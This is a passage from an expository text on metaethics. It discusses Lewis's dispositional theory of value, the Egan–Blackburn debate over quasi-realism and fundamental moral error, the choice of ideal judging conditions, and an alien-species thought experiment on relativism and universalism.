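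The example of the distant child may not fully provide the story Lewis asked for. In the example, natural selection gave all humans a preference for nearby children, no amount of information or imagination removes it, and the true score is 85. This explains in detail why people would settle on 50, but it doesn't explain why 85 is correct, except by asserting that distance doesn't matter. A realist can answer that basic moral truths may have no further explanation. The story will therefore convince people who already believe in independent moral truth, but Lewis could reasonably ask for more.

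Lewis was less comfortable with a related consequence. If humans had evolved to care nothing about other people's children, would it have been fine to let the nearby child die? He wrote that his theory doesn't quite imply that different dispositions would have made different things valuable, but that it comes "too close for comfort".

If the theory is only a proposal to change the concept, it may not help someone who worries about a shared bias and wants to know whether humans should care more about distant children. If we redefine "should" to refer to what humans would want at their best, that person can still ask why they should care about that. Svavarsdóttir discusses this as the "So What?" objection. She suggests that defenders of the theory treat questions of value as an exercise in thinking and feeling that has a point beyond getting the answer. She compares this to reading a thriller,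 where the reader doesn't want an oracle to name the killer on the first page.

### The Egan–Blackburn exchange

The same difficulty arises for *expressivists*, who think that "stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval of stealing and doesn't describe a fact. In his *quasi-realism*, Simon Blackburn tries to show that expressivists can still say everything ordinary people say about moral truth. "It is true that stealing is wrong", for instance, expresses the same disapproval.

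Doubt is harder to explain, because it is unclear what disapproval could be mistaken about. In 1998, Blackburn answered that he admires qualities such as information, imagination and coherence, and knows that people who lack them form bad opinions. He thought it would be "unpardonably smug" to consider himself an exception. On his account, when he worries that he is wrong, he is worrying that he would change his mind if he improved in these qualities.

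Andy Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), objected that this account leaves out the deepest kind of error. Bex-Priestley (2018), in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, sets out the argument. A belief is *stable* if the believer would keep it through every change that they would regard as an improvement. Egan argues that three claims conflict:

1. I have no guarantee, before looking at any evidence, against a kind of moral error that other people can make.
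2. People can have stable moral beliefs that are false. For example, a perfectly coherent Caligula might approve of torture, and no change he would accept as an improvement would alter his view.
3. On Blackburn's account, I can't have a stable moral belief that is false, because my belief is mistaken only if some improvement would lead me to give it up.

Together, the second and third claims give me a guarantee that Caligula lacks, which contradicts the first.

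Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan had confused changes that *are* improvements with changes that I would *regard* as improvements. He accepts that a belief is true if no real improvement would undermine it, but not that it is true if nothing I could recognise as an improvement would undermine it, since my standards might be so bad that I would reject the changes I need.

Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, agrees that Egan made this slip, but thinks Blackburn still has to explain what state of mind a person is in when they think, "My belief is stable, but it might be false." Sebastian Köhler had made a similar criticism. Ridge's solution distinguishes "would" from "could". Ana can believe that her view would survive every improvement while admitting that it might not, just as we can expect a train to arrive on time and admit that it could be late. Only someone who was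 *certain* their belief was stable would have to rule out error, and Ridge thinks that person is smug whether or not they are an expressivist.

Bex-Priestley answers that the problem returns even for people who aren't certain. An expressivist has to accept that *if* their belief is stable, it is true, and a realist doesn't. Suppose Ana thinks her belief has a 90 percent chance of being stable, and that it is false if it isn't. As an expressivist, she should give it a 10 percent chance of being false. As a realist, she might also think that a stable belief has a 20 percent chance of being false, which brings the total to

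0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28

Ridge has explained the first 10 points of doubt, but Egan was asking about the other 18.

Bex-Priestley accepts this result and gives up Egan's first claim. He doesn't think he is wiser than other people, and he has never met anyone as hopeless as Caligula. But he thinks expressivists can't coherently believe that they are permanently cut off from moral truth. He counts this as an advantage over realism because it answers the most radical sceptics.

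In *Fallibility without Facts*, Gamester (2021) tries to remove the asymmetry between oneself and others. He argues that if two reasonable people would still disagree after all the improvements each would accept, their question may have no determinate answer. In that case, neither is immune to an error that the other is making. He also thinks expressivists can make sense of being stably wrong by supposing that expressivism is false.

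To apply this to a bias shared by all humans, we can replace "I" with "we". Suppose humans share both a bias and the standards by which they recognise improvements. Under Blackburn's distinction, they could all be wrong at their best, because they might need improvements that no human would recognise. But then their stable judgments don't reveal the truth, so we still can't tell the bias apart from it. If we instead accept that humanity's stable beliefs must be true, we have a standard for moral truth, but we can no longer say that everyone might be wrong at their best.

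### Which conditions are ideal?

To use ideal judgment as an anchor, we have to say what makes conditions ideal. Suppose people would give these average scores under different conditions:

| Conditions | Nearby child | Distant child |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | 85 | 50 |
| Full information and an equally vivid picture of both children | 85 | 75 |
| Full information and calm detachment | 60 | 45 |

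Lewis's emphasis on imagination favours picturing things vividly, while Rawls, who wanted people to start from judgments they make when calm, might favour detachment. People who think we feel too little for distant children will regard vividness as a correction, while those who think vivid suffering clouds our judgment will regard it as a distortion. To decide between them, we have to judge how much such feelings should count, which looks like a moral judgment and could contain a shared bias.

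Switching from one set of conditions to another adds some number dⱼ to the truth about each case and subtracts it from the shared bias. This is the same freedom that made truth unidentifiable, but there is less of it. In the table, the truth about the distant child can be anywhere from 45 to 75, rather than 0 to 100. Letting the nearby child die is worse in every row.

If we accepted only the conclusions that hold under all reasonable conditions and treated the rest as indeterminate, we would still have to decide which conditions are reasonable. Suppose the judge must not know which child is nearby. The judge would then have to give both children the same score, so whether the nearby case is worse depends on whether we allow that condition.

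Letting our ideal selves choose the conditions might not give us a single answer. Bex-Priestley imagines a hall full of hypothetical observers with different amounts of information and sensitivity. He most admires one called Irene, but Irene might admire Jon more than herself, and Jon might admire Karen. The chain could end with someone who wouldn't change anything about herself, but it could also go round in a circle, continue forever, or split if Irene admires two people whose paths lead to different conclusions. Being satisfied with oneself is also no sign of good judgment, since many stubborn people are satisfied with themselves.

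The result also depends on which standards a person uses to evaluate the changes. Ridge distinguishes between the standards they have now, those they have at each step, and those they have at the end. Suppose Ana cares most about fairness. After reading more history, she comes to care most about loyalty, which leads her to lower her score for the distant child to 30. By the standards she had at each step, every change was an improvement, but by the standards she started with, the last one made her worse. Ridge prefers to define stability by the standards at each step, because a person has no rational way to abandon a belief that is stable in this sense.

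A more neutral approach uses only standards that apply to anything that acts. In the 2018 lecture *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?*, Smith gives the example of a fish that wrongly represents a place as having food and swims there. Its representation is defective because acting on it doesn't get the fish what it wants. People can also fail by ignoring evidence, pursuing a weak desire at the expense of a stronger one, or not using their self-control.

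Smith points out that none of these standards requires a person to have any particular basic desire, so he looks for a further standard that does. Without one, someone who simply cares more about nearby children could meet every standard on the list. If we define truth by these neutral standards alone, the gap between 50 and 85 may remain and count as correct. Richer standards might remove it, but we would need a reason to choose them.

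### A species that disagrees with us

Suppose we meet intelligent aliens who release their eggs into the sea and never know which young are their own. At their best, they would give both children a score of 85, while humans at their best would give one child 85 and the other 50.

A relativist can say that both species are right, because moral truth for humans depends on human judgment and moral truth for the aliens depends on theirs. Lewis's theory allows this, since "we" need not include everyone. But if "wrong" means "wrong for humans" when we use it and "wrong for aliens" when they do, then we and the aliens are talking about different things and don't disagree about the distant child.

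Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, tries to avoid this problem. In his version, claims about value are *de se*, meaning they are about oneself, like the belief "I am late." Two people can both believe this, and it can be true for only one of them. Similarly, humans and aliens could consider the same claim about the distant child, and it could be true for one species and false for the other. This gives them a common subject, but it doesn't satisfy anyone who thinks at most one species is right.

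A universalist thinks that one standard applies to both species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* describes Kantian constructivists, who derive moral obligations from what reason requires of all rational beings. Smith also thinks that moral standards apply to extraterrestrials, as long as they can understand how their actions affect other rational agents. He allows for differences in circumstances, such as a punch that harms a human body but might not harm an alien one. Such differences can't explain the disagreement about the distant child, because both species are judging the same child.

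If universalists define moral truth as what all rational agents would agree on, there might be no moral facts, because those agents might disagree. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* raises this objection to Smith's theory, using Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal. If the criminal could be fully rational and still have no desire to act morally, rational agents wouldn't all agree.

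Here is how the choice of judges affects the distant child:

| Whose ideal judgments define the truth | Truth about the distant child | Error in the human score of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 50 | 0 |
| All rational agents, if they would agree on 85 | 85 | −35 |
| All rational agents, if they would never agree | None | None, because there is no truth to miss |

If the universalist is right and all rational agents would agree on 85, then humans could be wrong even at their best. But human judgments would then no longer identify the truth, because a perfect survey of ideal humans would return 50 whatever the aliens thought. To find the truth, we would have to learn how other rational beings judge, or work out from the nature of rational agency what they would all accept.
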